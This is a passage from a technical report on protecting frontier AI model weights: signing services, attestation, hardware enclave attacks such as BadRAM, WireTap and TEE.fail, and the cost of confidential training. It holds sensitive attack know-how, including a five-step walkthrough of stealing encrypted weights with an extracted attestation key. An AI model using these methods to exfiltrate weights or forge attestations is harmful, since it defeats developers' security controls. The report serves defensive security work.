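The rate limit and the log have to be in the signing service, because the attacker can switch off anything in the guest. The limit must also allow legitimate work. If 3,000 employees log in between 9:00 and 10:00, the server needs 50 signatures a minute, so a limit of one a minute would lock nearly everyone out. That limit is enough for a release key that signs a few updates a week.

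Even 120 signatures may be too many, because a single token for an administrator's account or a single malicious update could be enough to cause serious harm. Signatures also remain valid after the break-in ends. If tokens last eight hours, one signed in the attacker's final minute will work for nearly eight hours after the attacker loses access. The developer can use the log to identify and cancel these tokens, provided the systems that accept them check for cancellations. If the attacker has copied the key, the developer has no list of the signatures made with the copy, and so has to revoke the key and every legitimate signature made with it.

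The security engineer Ryan Hurst traces many of the large thefts from early cryptocurrency exchanges to wallets connected to the network with too little separation, which intruders used as signing oracles (*A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, Unmitigated Risk blog, 2026). A payment takes only one signature, and the exchange can't cancel it afterwards.

### Controls on what the service signs

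A signing service often receives only a hash, which doesn't reveal what the guest wants signed. The developer can instead make the guest send the whole request and have the service check its content. For example, the service could refuse to sign login tokens that are for administrator accounts or last more than an hour. These checks add little delay, but they require more code, which may have flaws. The service will also reject legitimate requests in a new format until someone updates the rules. An attacker can still obtain any token that the rules allow, such as one that gives an hour's access as an ordinary engineer.

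The service can also use attestation to check which program is requesting a signature. Parker's system measures that program and protects its code from changes by the guest's kernel. This prevents malware from using its own program to request signatures, but the malware may still feed false data to the approved program. Measuring the program once per session keeps the delay small. After an update, the new version can't get signatures until someone approves its measurement.

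Parker adds an optional step in which the user confirms each signature in a window that malware in the guest can't control. He rejects using a puzzle that only a human can solve, because malware could show the user a puzzle for its own request, then claim the answer was wrong and show another for the user's request. Neither method suits a login server that signs tokens continuously with no user present to respond.

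People have time to review requests to use a release key. Under quorum approval, the service might require signatures from any three of five engineers, which may delay a release by minutes or hours. If each engineer is independently available 90% of the time, at least three are available 99% of the time, but all five are available only 59% of the time. A lower quorum makes delays less likely, but an attacker then needs to deceive fewer people.

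With an ordinary quorum, one machine counts the approvals and uses the key, so an attacker who takes over that machine can use the key without the approvals. Threshold signatures remove this weak point by dividing the key among several machines. In RSA, a signature on a message hash m is m^d mod N, where d is the private key and N is public. The developer can split d into two numbers that add up to it. One machine raises m to the first number, the other raises m to the second, and the product of their results mod N is the signature.

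Suppose N is 33, d is 7 and m is 2. The machines hold 2 and 5, so they compute 2^2 = 4 and 2^5 = 32. The product is 128, which equals 2^7 and leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33, so the machines get the right result without either one holding 7. Real keys are hundreds of digits long. More elaborate schemes let any two of three machines sign, so one can fail without stopping the service. The machines must exchange messages for each signature, and some signature algorithms need several rounds.

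Splitting a signing key across several machines prevents an attacker from stealing it from any one of them, but it doesn't prevent misuse if every machine signs whatever the compromised guest sends. Each machine has to check the request independently, and the machines should preferably run different software and have different administrators.

Short-lived keys limit how long a stolen key is useful. If a server's signing key expires after a day, a thief can use a copy for at most a day, provided the systems checking signatures enforce the expiry date. An attacker who still controls the guest can renew the key just as the guest would. Renewal adds almost no delay to each signature, but if the renewal service is down for longer than the key's remaining life, the server can't sign.

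A transparency log is a public or shared record that the service can add to but can't remove entries from unnoticed. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in the same way until one hash covers every entry. Proving that one of 72,000 signatures is in the log takes about 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. If the systems that check signatures require this proof, a thief with a copied key also has to get each forgery into the log, where the developer can see it.

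Each signature must wait until the log has recorded the entry, so a log outage stops all signing. Many certificate authorities have avoided that wait by accepting a log's promise to publish a certificate later. Unmitigated Risk describes a newer design, Merkle Tree Certificates, in which the authority logs a batch of certificates and signs their combined hash. Each certificate then includes proof that it was logged instead of its own signature, so the authority can't issue one without logging it.

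### Hurst's certificate authority

Hurst combines several of these controls in a certificate authority. According to Unmitigated Risk's *A CA That Produces Evidence, Not Promises*, it runs on Amazon's and Google's clouds but isn't yet in production. Its two main parts are a registration authority, which decides whether a request meets the policy, and what Hurst calls the signing oracle, which checks that decision and obtains the signature. Each runs in its own attested environment with its own keys, and they exchange data only after verifying each other's measurements.

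An employee who receives a new smart card gets a certificate as follows:

1. The card generates a key pair. With a key that the manufacturer installed, it signs a statement that the private key can't leave the card.
2. The registration authority verifies the statement, looks the employee up in the company's directory, applies the policy and signs its decision.
3. The signing oracle verifies the card's statement again. It checks the certificate's type and validity period, rejects repeated requests and confirms that this registration authority may ask for such a certificate.
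4. An HSM makes the signature only if the signing oracle's measurement matches a published image.
5. The signing oracle produces a new attestation tied to this certificate.
6. A log records the certificate, and independent witnesses countersign the log before the employee receives it.

An attacker who takes over the registration authority can't get a smart-card certificate for a key on their own laptop, because they can't supply the manufacturer's statement. They might still get a website certificate for someone else's site, because the signing oracle relies on the registration authority to check whether the applicant controls the domain. Hurst acknowledges this and proposes that the signing oracle check signed domain records or reports from independent observers, but the current version doesn't check either.

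If an HSM holds the key, an attacker who compromises the signing oracle can only request signatures. Hurst also allows a version in which a key service releases the key into the signing oracle's memory, where the attacker could copy it.

Hurst argues that a new attestation for every signature closes the gap between a check at startup and a certificate issued hours later. The new attestation ties each certificate to a particular machine and image, which a cached token can't do, but like the startup check, it wouldn't reveal an exploit in the running program. The design relies on the signing oracle's narrow connection and on Go, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, to protect against such exploits.

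The policy can also fail when information is missing. Hurst writes it in Cedar, a language for access rules, and the system skips any rule that refers to missing information. A rule that forbids certificates for devices with a high risk rating would therefore have no effect on a device with no rating. Hurst's build tools reject any rule that refers to information that might be missing, unless the rule first checks that the information exists.

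Certificates last seven days. Separate keys sign the certificates for smart cards, servers and other uses, so a stolen key affects only one group. Hurst gives no figures for delay or cost, but the design has many parts that must all work. If the registration authority, signing oracle, HSM, log and witnesses are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the system can't sign for about 3.6 hours a month, compared with 44 minutes for a single part. Machines with seven-day certificates can keep working through such outages if they renew a few days early, but a login server that needs a signature for every token can't issue tokens until signing resumes.

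### Narrow interfaces to weights

These designs don't work for weights, because the guest needs them unencrypted to run the model. Lixom, for example, has 512 bytes of protected registers, and the hypothetical developer's weights are about four billion times larger. The developer could move the whole inference program to privilege level 0, but any flaws in the program would move with it.

A developer can limit access to the machines that hold the weights to an interface that accepts a few kinds of request and never returns the weights. RAND observes that most uses of a model don't require free access to read the weights. For example, a product team needs answers to prompts, and a safety team may need test scores, both of which the interface can provide.

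In Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, the weight enclave includes the systems for training a model and studying its internal workings. Other systems send requests across its boundary. Only signed software that has passed testing may run inside. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, even if an attacker takes over a guest system inside the enclave undetected.

The limit gives less protection when the model has to send out more text. If the hypothetical developer's model produces 10,000 tokens a second and each token takes 4 bytes, the limit must be at least 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, an attacker would need about 19 months to send out 2 terabytes. For a popular service that produces a million tokens a second, the limit would have to be 100 times higher, and the theft would take less than six days.

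Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave to reduce the traffic, for example by removing the model's reasoning before sending an answer. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the tokens, the developer can cut the limit to a tenth, and stealing the weights would take almost 16 years instead of 19 months. They acknowledge that the method works only when the weights are much larger than the necessary output. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right about different systems, since a limit that barely affects an internal research model could cripple a public service.

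An interface can also leak through a combination of requests that each look harmless, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. For example, it may be necessary to have one operation that copies a block of weights to a working area and another that sends a working area's contents to another machine, but together they export the weights. One remedy is for the accelerator to check the order of operations as well as each operation. Another is to combine the steps into larger fixed programs and verify that no sequence of those programs can leak the weights. This second remedy gives researchers less freedom to try new methods, and every change requires another check.

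Even with a perfect interface, an attacker who controls a guest with permission to send prompts can use the model, much as a signing oracle lets an attacker get signatures without the key. The attacker can then collect the answers and train another model to imitate the original. Rate limits and logs help here too, but the attacker's prompts may look like ordinary work.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) extends the idea to entire buildings. It proposes strict internal partitions, links that physically carry data in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but it now believes developers could build these centres to that level with proven technology, and it recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. The centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted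 physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that updates its model and serving software every few weeks would have trouble with those limits.

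## Laboratory attacks on trusted hardware

RAND's restrictions on physical access address a weakness in attestation. A key-release service trusts a server's attestation because the processor signed it, but that trust assumes that nobody can tamper with the server's memory or learn the processor's signing key. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly shown that this assumption fails on commercial servers, in one case with less than $10 of equipment.

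### Two addresses for one piece of memory

A server's memory comes in removable modules, each with a chip that reports the module's size to the processor. In the BadRAM attack of 2024, researchers altered the chip so that the module appeared to be twice its real size. As SecurityWeek explains, two addresses then led to the same location. AMD's SEV-SNP controls the host's access to each block of memory by its address, so the host could use the second address to reach a guest's memory.

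The host still saw only ciphertext, but it could save an old piece and put it back later, and the processor would decrypt it as if it were current. In ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, the researchers describe faking attestation reports and inserting back doors into protected guests. Intel's SGX prevented them from replaying or corrupting ciphertext, but they could see which locations a program wrote to.

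BadRAM affects AMD's third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors, according to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3015, December 2024* (2024). An attacker usually needs physical access to alter the memory module, but some manufacturers leave its chip unlocked, so a host administrator might be able to alter it with software. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity, 5.3 out of 10, in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. AMD released firmware that checks the module's reported size at startup.

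Many of the same researchers got around that check in 2025 with Battering RAM, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module. It behaves normally during startup and redirects addresses only after the attacker switches it on. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the device costs under 50 euros and requires limited physical access to the motherboard. It must stay in the server while the attacker uses it.

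Battering RAM works against Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on machines with DDR4 memory, an older standard, and lets an attacker corrupt or replay encrypted data (researchers quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). In its notice *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which appears to concern this attack, AMD says it plans no mitigation because the attack is outside its threat model, the list of attackers the product is meant to resist.

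### Reading encrypted memory without the key

WireTap, from September 2025, only observes the memory traffic. It works because these processors always produce the same ciphertext when they encrypt the same value at the same address. If a location can contain only 0 or 1, for example, it has only two possible ciphertexts, and an attacker who learns which is which can read the location without the encryption key.

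The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used this weakness on Intel's third-generation Xeon with DDR4 memory to extract the key that signs SGX attestations. The second-hand parts cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

The researchers then tried the key on the test version of Secret Network, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs. Secret Network is a blockchain whose approved machines share a secret seed. The test network accepted the researchers' forged attestation and sent them the seed. According to the article, extracting the key took under 45 minutes.

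A month later, the same team extended the attack to DDR5, the newer memory standard. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors, again for less than $1,000. They compare this with about $170,000 for a memory-watching setup in a 2020 paper, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues. That earlier attack, called Membuster, revealed only which addresses a program used.

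TEE.fail also requires control of the host's operating system, because the equipment can monitor only part of the memory at once. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) and about 15 according to the Ritual employee, either of which might fit within a maintenance visit.

On a fully updated Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that let them sign an attestation with any measurements they liked. On the AMD machine, they extracted signing keys that OpenSSL was using inside a protected guest. An attacker could steal a developer's token-signing key from a guest's memory this way. AMD's Zen 5 Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the host's software from reading a guest's ciphertext, but it doesn't stop a device attached to the memory from reading it.

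Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected platforms and treats the attack as out of scope. Intel has indicated that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. AMD doesn't plan a mitigation either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

### Attacks that need only software

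Confidential virtual machines should resist a rogue administrator who controls the host remotely. In 2026, researchers presented Fabricked, an attack on AMD's EPYC servers that such an administrator could carry out without physical access or code inside the guest. It misdirects memory traffic inside the processor during startup. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack lets the host read and write all of a guest's memory and forge attestation reports, and it worked every time in the researchers' tests.

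Shen and Qin (2026) report in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that AMD has issued updates with higher version numbers for this and related flaws. A key-release service can therefore refuse older versions, as long as a machine with old firmware can't falsely appear updated.

AMD designed its attestation keys so that an attacker who breaks old firmware would be unable to sign as a newer version. Each processor repeatedly hashes a secret seed to derive a key for its firmware version, with more rounds for older versions. Newer firmware can compute the older keys by continuing to hash, but older firmware can't reverse the hash to compute a newer key.

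Shen and Qin defeated this design on AMD's EPYC 7413, a third-generation (Milan) processor. They loaded outdated firmware and exploited a known flaw to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then recovered the seed because the hardware didn't properly protect its permanent storage against changes. With the seed, they could compute the key for every firmware version, including future ones. The attack required control of the host and its stored firmware, but not physical access.

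AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But an attacker can deliberately load the old firmware and use the seed to sign reports that falsely give the newest firmware version. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, so their work doesn't show that later processors have the same weakness.

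Another attack, BadAML, exploits gaps in what the measurement covers, without targeting the attestation key. At startup, the host gives the guest tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the guest's kernel runs with access to its encrypted memory. If the measurement doesn't cover the tables, a malicious host can insert its own instructions and the guest will still report approved measurements. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an SEV-SNP machine. Measuring the tables would close the gap, but the verifier would also need approved values to compare the results with.

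Attacks through side channels, such as power use or memory access patterns, are less conspicuous. In PowerHooK, researchers used software power readings to recover bytes of an AES encryption key from AMD guests. Even a small leak like this could expose the 32-byte data key. AMD responded that a supported SEV-SNP setting can restrict or disable the host's access to those readings.

Other researchers have built general tools for finding side channels. TDXRay traces how Intel TDX guests use memory, and SNPeek collects and analyses side-channel data from AMD guests. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that used changes in ciphertext to extract model weights. The attack shows that weights can leak as well as keys, although a 2-terabyte model spread across many GPUs would be a much larger target.

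AMD classifies these techniques as known and outside its threat model in *SNPeek* and *TDXRay*. It recommends constant-time code, whose timing and memory access don't depend on secrets. This helps against many side channels, but the OpenSSL code in the TEE.fail experiment was constant-time and still leaked its keys through the ciphertext.

### From an attestation key to the weights

Suppose an attacker has extracted the attestation key of a server on the hypothetical developer's approved list. They also have a copy of the encrypted weights from a poorly guarded backup. The rest of the theft could happen on their own computer:

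1. The attacker asks the key-release service for the data key and receives a fresh nonce.
2. They write a report that contains the nonce, the approved server's identifier, the measurements of version 12 and their own public key.
3. They add a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere and sign the whole with the stolen attestation key.
4. The service finds that all five rules are satisfied and encrypts the data key to the attacker's public key.
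5. The attacker decrypts the data key and uses it to open the weights.

The service has followed its policy correctly throughout, but the extracted attestation key has become a bearer credential.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the GPU step by passing Nvidia's attestation with evidence from a different computer while running the workload without any TEE protection. They didn't need to break the GPU, because the processor's report was the only proof that the GPU belonged to the same machine.

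The developer can make the theft harder by accepting key requests only from the data centre's internal network. The attacker would then also need access to that network, but might already have it if they controlled the host well enough to extract the key.

### Physical access and the vendors' threat model

AMD and Intel both exclude physical attacks such as TEE.fail from the protections they promise. AMD still released updates in December 2025 against a physical attack on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these updates as an additional layer of defence. But an update can't fix a weakness in how the hardware encrypts memory.

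The exclusion is reasonable for a developer that guards its own servers. A developer that rents servers has to rely on the provider's physical security, just as one that ships weights to a customer relies on the customer's. The provider's staff may have both the physical access and the control of the host that TEE.fail requires.

Physical access to a server and administrative access to it often belong to different people. A technician who replaces memory modules may have no password for the host, and an administrator may never enter the building. If a developer keeps those jobs separate, an insider would need an accomplice or a second break-in to carry out an attack like TEE.fail, which requires both kinds of access.

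A state could recruit both people or control the building. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, accepts that cameras and locked cages deter ordinary physical attacks, but considers key extraction comparatively easy under an international treaty, where the country under inspection would have the machines. Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models for commercial AI accelerators also exclude physical attacks. In their draft standard, they ask for tamper protection wherever data are unencrypted during computation.

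The experiments show that the guarantees can fail, but they don't measure how often an attacker would succeed in a guarded data centre. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* points out that the researchers behind WireTap and Battering RAM began with full access to the server's hardware and software. Fabricked's 100% success rate likewise applies only once the attacker controls the host. A real intruder would first have to gain that access or control unnoticed.

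Laboratory attacks become realistic when a key-release service accepts any genuine processor, because an attacker can work on their own server at home for as long as necessary. The WireTap researchers obtained Secret Network's seed in a similar way.

### Which defences address which attacks

Guards and locked racks protect against the physical attacks. The Ritual employee describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical control at Google's data centres, and argues that a hardware attack there would involve too many people to hide easily. Protection also has to begin before the server arrives, because an attestation key extracted during shipping will still work after the developer adds the server to its list.

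A list of known machines blocks keys taken from any machine not on it. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing individual processors known to be in secure places, as rule 1 of the hypothetical developer's policy does. The developer can easily maintain the list for servers it owns. In a public cloud, the provider may move a guest to different hardware, so the developer would need the provider's help to keep the list accurate.

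Proof of location is meant to solve that problem. According to the Ritual employee, an Intel TDX report from Google's data centre looked the same as one from a home laboratory running Google's published firmware. Two schemes would add information about who holds the hardware. In Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, while Proof of Cloud relies on human witnesses to confirm that a provider has the hardware.

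Neither scheme was ready for wide use when the Ritual employee assessed them. Intel hadn't released the tools, and no equivalent existed for AMD. Proof of Cloud required a person to check each processor, which doesn't scale to a large data centre. Both schemes also depend on an endorser. An operator's signature doesn't rule out a dishonest technician inside the building, and the signing key also needs protection.

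Revocation helps once the developer knows that a key has leaked. Under Intel's ownership scheme, a factory reset gives the processor a new identifier and invalidates old endorsements. But a device that only monitors memory may leave no trace in the server's logs, so the developer might not know when to revoke. A reset also doesn't fix the hardware flaw, and revocation can't recall a data key that the service has already released.

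Requiring a minimum firmware version protects against flaws that an update can fix. After Google's researchers found a way to load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor, AMD issued an update and said that guests can verify it through attestation. Gloria Z advises treating older versions as insecure as soon as a fix exists. A version requirement doesn't help against TEE.fail, which worked on fully updated machines. It also doesn't help on Milan processors, because an attacker with the stolen seed can sign for any version, so a cautious developer would stop allowing its weights on that processor family.

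| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Physical access to a memory module, or software access if it is unlocked | Updated firmware; guarded premises | A register, if the altered machine is on it |
| Battering RAM | Physical access, with a device left in the server | Guarded premises; memory integrity and replay protection | The startup check added after BadRAM |
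| WireTap and TEE.fail | Physical access for minutes, plus control of the host | Guarded premises; a register or proof of location if the key came from elsewhere | Firmware minimums |
| Fabricked | Software control of the host | Firmware minimums | Guarded premises |
| Seed extraction on Milan | Software control of the host and its stored firmware | Refusing Milan processors | Firmware minimums; guarded premises |
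| Side channels | Usually software control of the host | Newer processor features; constant-time code, in many cases | Guarded premises |

Stronger memory encryption would remove the cause of several attacks. Integrity protection detects altered data, and freshness protection detects old data that an attacker has put back. Together they would counter the replay and corruption in BadRAM and Battering RAM. They wouldn't stop WireTap or TEE.fail, which only read memory. To stop those, the processor would have to encrypt the same value differently each time.

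Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger protections of this kind but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel dropped those protections to support up to 1 terabyte on servers. The hypothetical developer's weights are about 4,000 times larger than the old limit, so returning to that design isn't practical. Chuang and colleagues call for more research into encryption that is both strong and scalable, and they expect attacks on the memory connection to remain viable for the foreseeable future.

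## Whether the controls work in large training clusters

Intel gave up some of SGX's memory protection so that the rest could cover a whole server. Training a frontier model takes thousands of servers, each handling parts of the same weights. Suppose the hypothetical developer trains its next 2-terabyte model on 2,000 servers with eight GPUs each. The access rule would have to hold across 16,000 GPUs and the network between them for months, while machines break and researchers change the code.

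### Admitting 2,000 servers as a group

An inference server that fails attestation doesn't get the data key, and the other servers can keep running without it. But training servers depend on one another and exchange results at every step, so a server that joined without passing attestation would receive data from servers that had passed.

Those results need as much protection as the weights. In the simplest training method, each step follows one formula:

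new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that indicates how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors. Someone who knows the starting weights and the learning rate and records every gradient can calculate the final weights. Practical training methods use longer formulas, but an eavesdropper could compute those too. The developer therefore has to encrypt the traffic between GPUs as well as the weights file.

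A central verifier can check each server once and give those that pass a short-lived certificate, which they present to one another before opening an encrypted connection. This is simpler than having the servers check one another, because 2,000 servers form 1,999,000 pairs. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerators themselves to authenticate one another before exchanging data, so that nobody has to trust the host to report accurately on its GPUs.

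If every server must pass, a single lapse can hold up a training run. If each server has a 99.9% chance of having the right firmware and settings, and lapses are independent, all 2,000 pass only about 14% of the time. The developer needs spare servers and a scheduler that leaves out any that fail. Otherwise its staff will be tempted to loosen the policy whenever a run is late.

Attestation also has to cover the switches that connect the GPUs. In Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 servers, a host program called Fabric Manager decides which GPUs can exchange data over NVLink, a fast connection between GPUs. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran protected guests on such a server. Two guests could run at once, each using its own group of GPUs and seeing no others. A guest could verify its GPUs and their confidential mode, but not the Fabric Manager program or the routing tables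 in the switches, so it had to trust the host about where its traffic could go. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that can attest itself, and signing the routing tables.

### Measured costs of inference

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang timed a large matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays arise when data and commands pass between the processor's TEE and the GPU, or between GPUs.

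*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared runs with and without protection on the same machine with eight B200 GPUs. Each command to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. A common inference program sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so protection added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without it. When a test program bundled all its commands into one, most of the delay disappeared.

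Software can greatly affect how much confidential mode slows a GPU. On one GPU, standard software produced 34% to 39% less text in confidential mode. The software normally copies each result to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step, but confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread and made related changes, the loss was about 1% in most tests, though they used a different model.

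Yin and Wang found the same problem on the B300, where one model produced 26% less text. The loss was smaller, about 10%, on the RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU, because a faster GPU shortens the calculations but not the protected transfers. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the lost output. Many of their figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also reports a measurable slowdown on the GPU generation before Blackwell and leaves tests with several GPUs for later work.

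### Measured costs of training

GPUs exchange far more data in training. Asad and Grunseid trained a model with 41 billion parameters (weights) on their eight B200s, and a step took 13% longer with protection (15.8 seconds, up from 13.95). They attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between GPUs and don't expect software to remove it. At that rate, a 90-day run would take almost 12 extra days unless the hypothetical developer added about 260 servers.

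*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger slowdowns. In the training method it studies, every GPU has a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The GPUs then add up their gradients in a ring. Each GPU sends part of its gradient to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes on the sum. With N GPUs, this takes 2 × (N − 1) rounds, and the sender must encrypt every message and the receiver must decrypt it. Four GPUs need 6 rounds. A single ring of 16,000 would need 31,998, so operators of large clusters have a strong reason to arrange their GPUs differently.

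On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average with protection on, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, an older language model. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger batches reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03. These results don't predict performance on Blackwell well, because Asad and Grunseid found that encryption there reduced the bandwidth of the links between GPUs by only 10% to 18%. But a very small message between GPUs took about four times as long to arrive, so programs that send many small messages will still run more slowly.

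| Work | GPUs | Model | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | 1.5% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | About 3%, or 14% with short answers | Asad and Grunseid |
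| Inference | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, standard software | 26% less output | Yin and Wang |
| Training | Eight B200s | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | Steps 13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s | 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | Steps 24% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s | About 43 billion parameters, only some active at a time | Steps 11% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
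| Training | Four GPUs | GPT-2-XL | Steps 41.6 times as long, or 3.03 times after tuning | Lee and colleagues |

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang at Phala, so all four have a commercial interest in confidential computing. Workshop Labs, which builds private fine-tuning, claims that its Silo system adds less than 10% overhead. Tinfoil (2026), which supplies Workshop Labs with enclaves, describes a design in which customers' training data enter an enclave encrypted and the resulting weights never leave it. Fine-tuning an existing model usually takes much less hardware than training a frontier model from scratch, so low overhead in fine-tuning wouldn't show that overhead would also be low on 16,000 GPUs.

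### From one machine to many

The largest known public test of confidential training used eight GPUs in one machine. No public measurement at frontier scale has come to light.

The 13% figure may not apply to a cluster, because confidential mode changes how data move between machines. Normally, a server's network card reads GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data must go from the GPU to its processor, across the network to another processor and then to the other GPU. The connection between processor and GPU carried about 10 gigabytes a second in confidential mode, compared with more than 50 without it. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure transfers between machines.

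Suppose a training step spends a fifth of its time waiting for network transfers, and the detour makes those transfers five times slower. The waiting then takes as long as the whole step did before, so the step takes 80% longer. The real slowdown could be much lower if the GPUs can calculate while they wait, or higher if the run needs more communication.

A new standard called TDISP should remove the detour by letting a protected guest connect securely to a GPU and a network card, which could then exchange data directly. Both devices and their drivers must support TDISP, and that support wasn't available on Asad and Grunseid's machine. In another post, Tinfoil (2026) says that Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, will support enclaves that span several machines. That would address the problem of protecting training across a cluster, but the post gives no measurements.

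### Two failures a day

If each of the 2,000 servers fails once in 1,000 days, the cluster has two failures a day. Each failure stops the run, because the remaining servers need the failed server's share of the work. The developer replaces the server, and the whole cluster resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state.

Suppose a cluster of 2,000 servers restarts twice a day, and the developer attests every server at each restart. If the verifier can handle 50 servers a second, each check takes 40 seconds. That adds up to 80 seconds a day, or less than 0.1% of the cluster's time. If the verifier could handle only one server a second, each check would take 33 minutes, and the two checks would take up almost 5% of the day.

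Real clusters may fail more often. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or almost eight a day. A cluster of that size would spend a little over five minutes a day on attestation at 50 servers a second. Even if newer hardware failed several times as often, attestation would still take only a small part of the day.

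Other parts of a restart could take longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model into a confidential GPU with the standard program. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several secure connections in advance and using them in parallel. Setting up a group of GPUs in Fabric Manager took another 10 to 20 seconds. Asad and Grunseid didn't time attestation or the startup of a protected guest, so the rate of 50 checks a second in this example is an assumption.

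The developer could reduce the delay further by attesting only the replacement server during a restart and checking the others on a schedule. Checking all 2,000 once an hour takes fewer than one check a second. This would fit the draft SL5 standard, in which Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous attestation with a log that reveals tampering. An hourly check can find a server that has restarted with old firmware, but not a compromised guest.

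Each checkpoint contains a full copy of the weights, so a cluster that saves one every hour for 90 days leaves the developer with 2,160 copies to protect. The developer can encrypt each copy with its own data key and destroy the key when it no longer needs the copy. It should also number and sign the checkpoints. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could make the cluster resume from an old or altered one. Researchers sometimes go back to an earlier checkpoint after a run goes wrong, and the policy could require a second person to approve that.

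### When the verifier is down

A running cluster needs the verifier only when something fails. If the verifier is down for an hour and the cluster has two failures a day at random times, the chance of a failure during the outage is about 8%, or about 28% at Meta's rate. If a failure did occur, all 16,000 GPUs would sit idle until someone repaired the verifier.

Running several verifiers makes this less likely. Suppose the developer has three, each available 99.9% of the time, and a server needs approval from any two. If they fail independently, at least two are working 99.9997% of the time. The expected interruption falls from about 43 minutes a month with one verifier to about 8 seconds.

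The two-of-three rule also helps against an attacker who takes over one verifier, since one approval isn't enough to admit a server. If any verifier could approve a server alone, the cluster would be slightly more available, but an attacker would need to take over only one of the three. In either case, the verifiers need separate administrators and preferably different software. A bad update to their shared list of approved measurements could make all three reject every server or accept a malicious one.

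The developer could also let servers keep using recent approvals during an outage. That keeps the cluster running, but a server whose approval the developer has just withdrawn could rejoin it. An emergency rule that skips attestation would be worse, because an attacker could cause an outage to trigger it.

### Researchers who change the code every day

Inference software might change every few weeks. Researchers may want to change training code many times a day, and each change alters a measurement.

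Suppose 200 researchers each submit three changes a day, and two reviewers each spend ten minutes on every change. The reviews take 200 hours a day, which is full-time work for 25 people. Tired reviewers will also miss things. Automated tests can reduce the work, but they mostly catch accidental mistakes, and an attacker who knows the tests can write code that passes them.

The developer could avoid most of the reviews by approving a Python interpreter, the program that runs code in the language most researchers use, and letting it run any script. A script could then copy the weights while the server's measurements still matched the approved ones, because the measurements would not cover the script. They are useful only if they, or a separate signature, also cover the scripts and settings.

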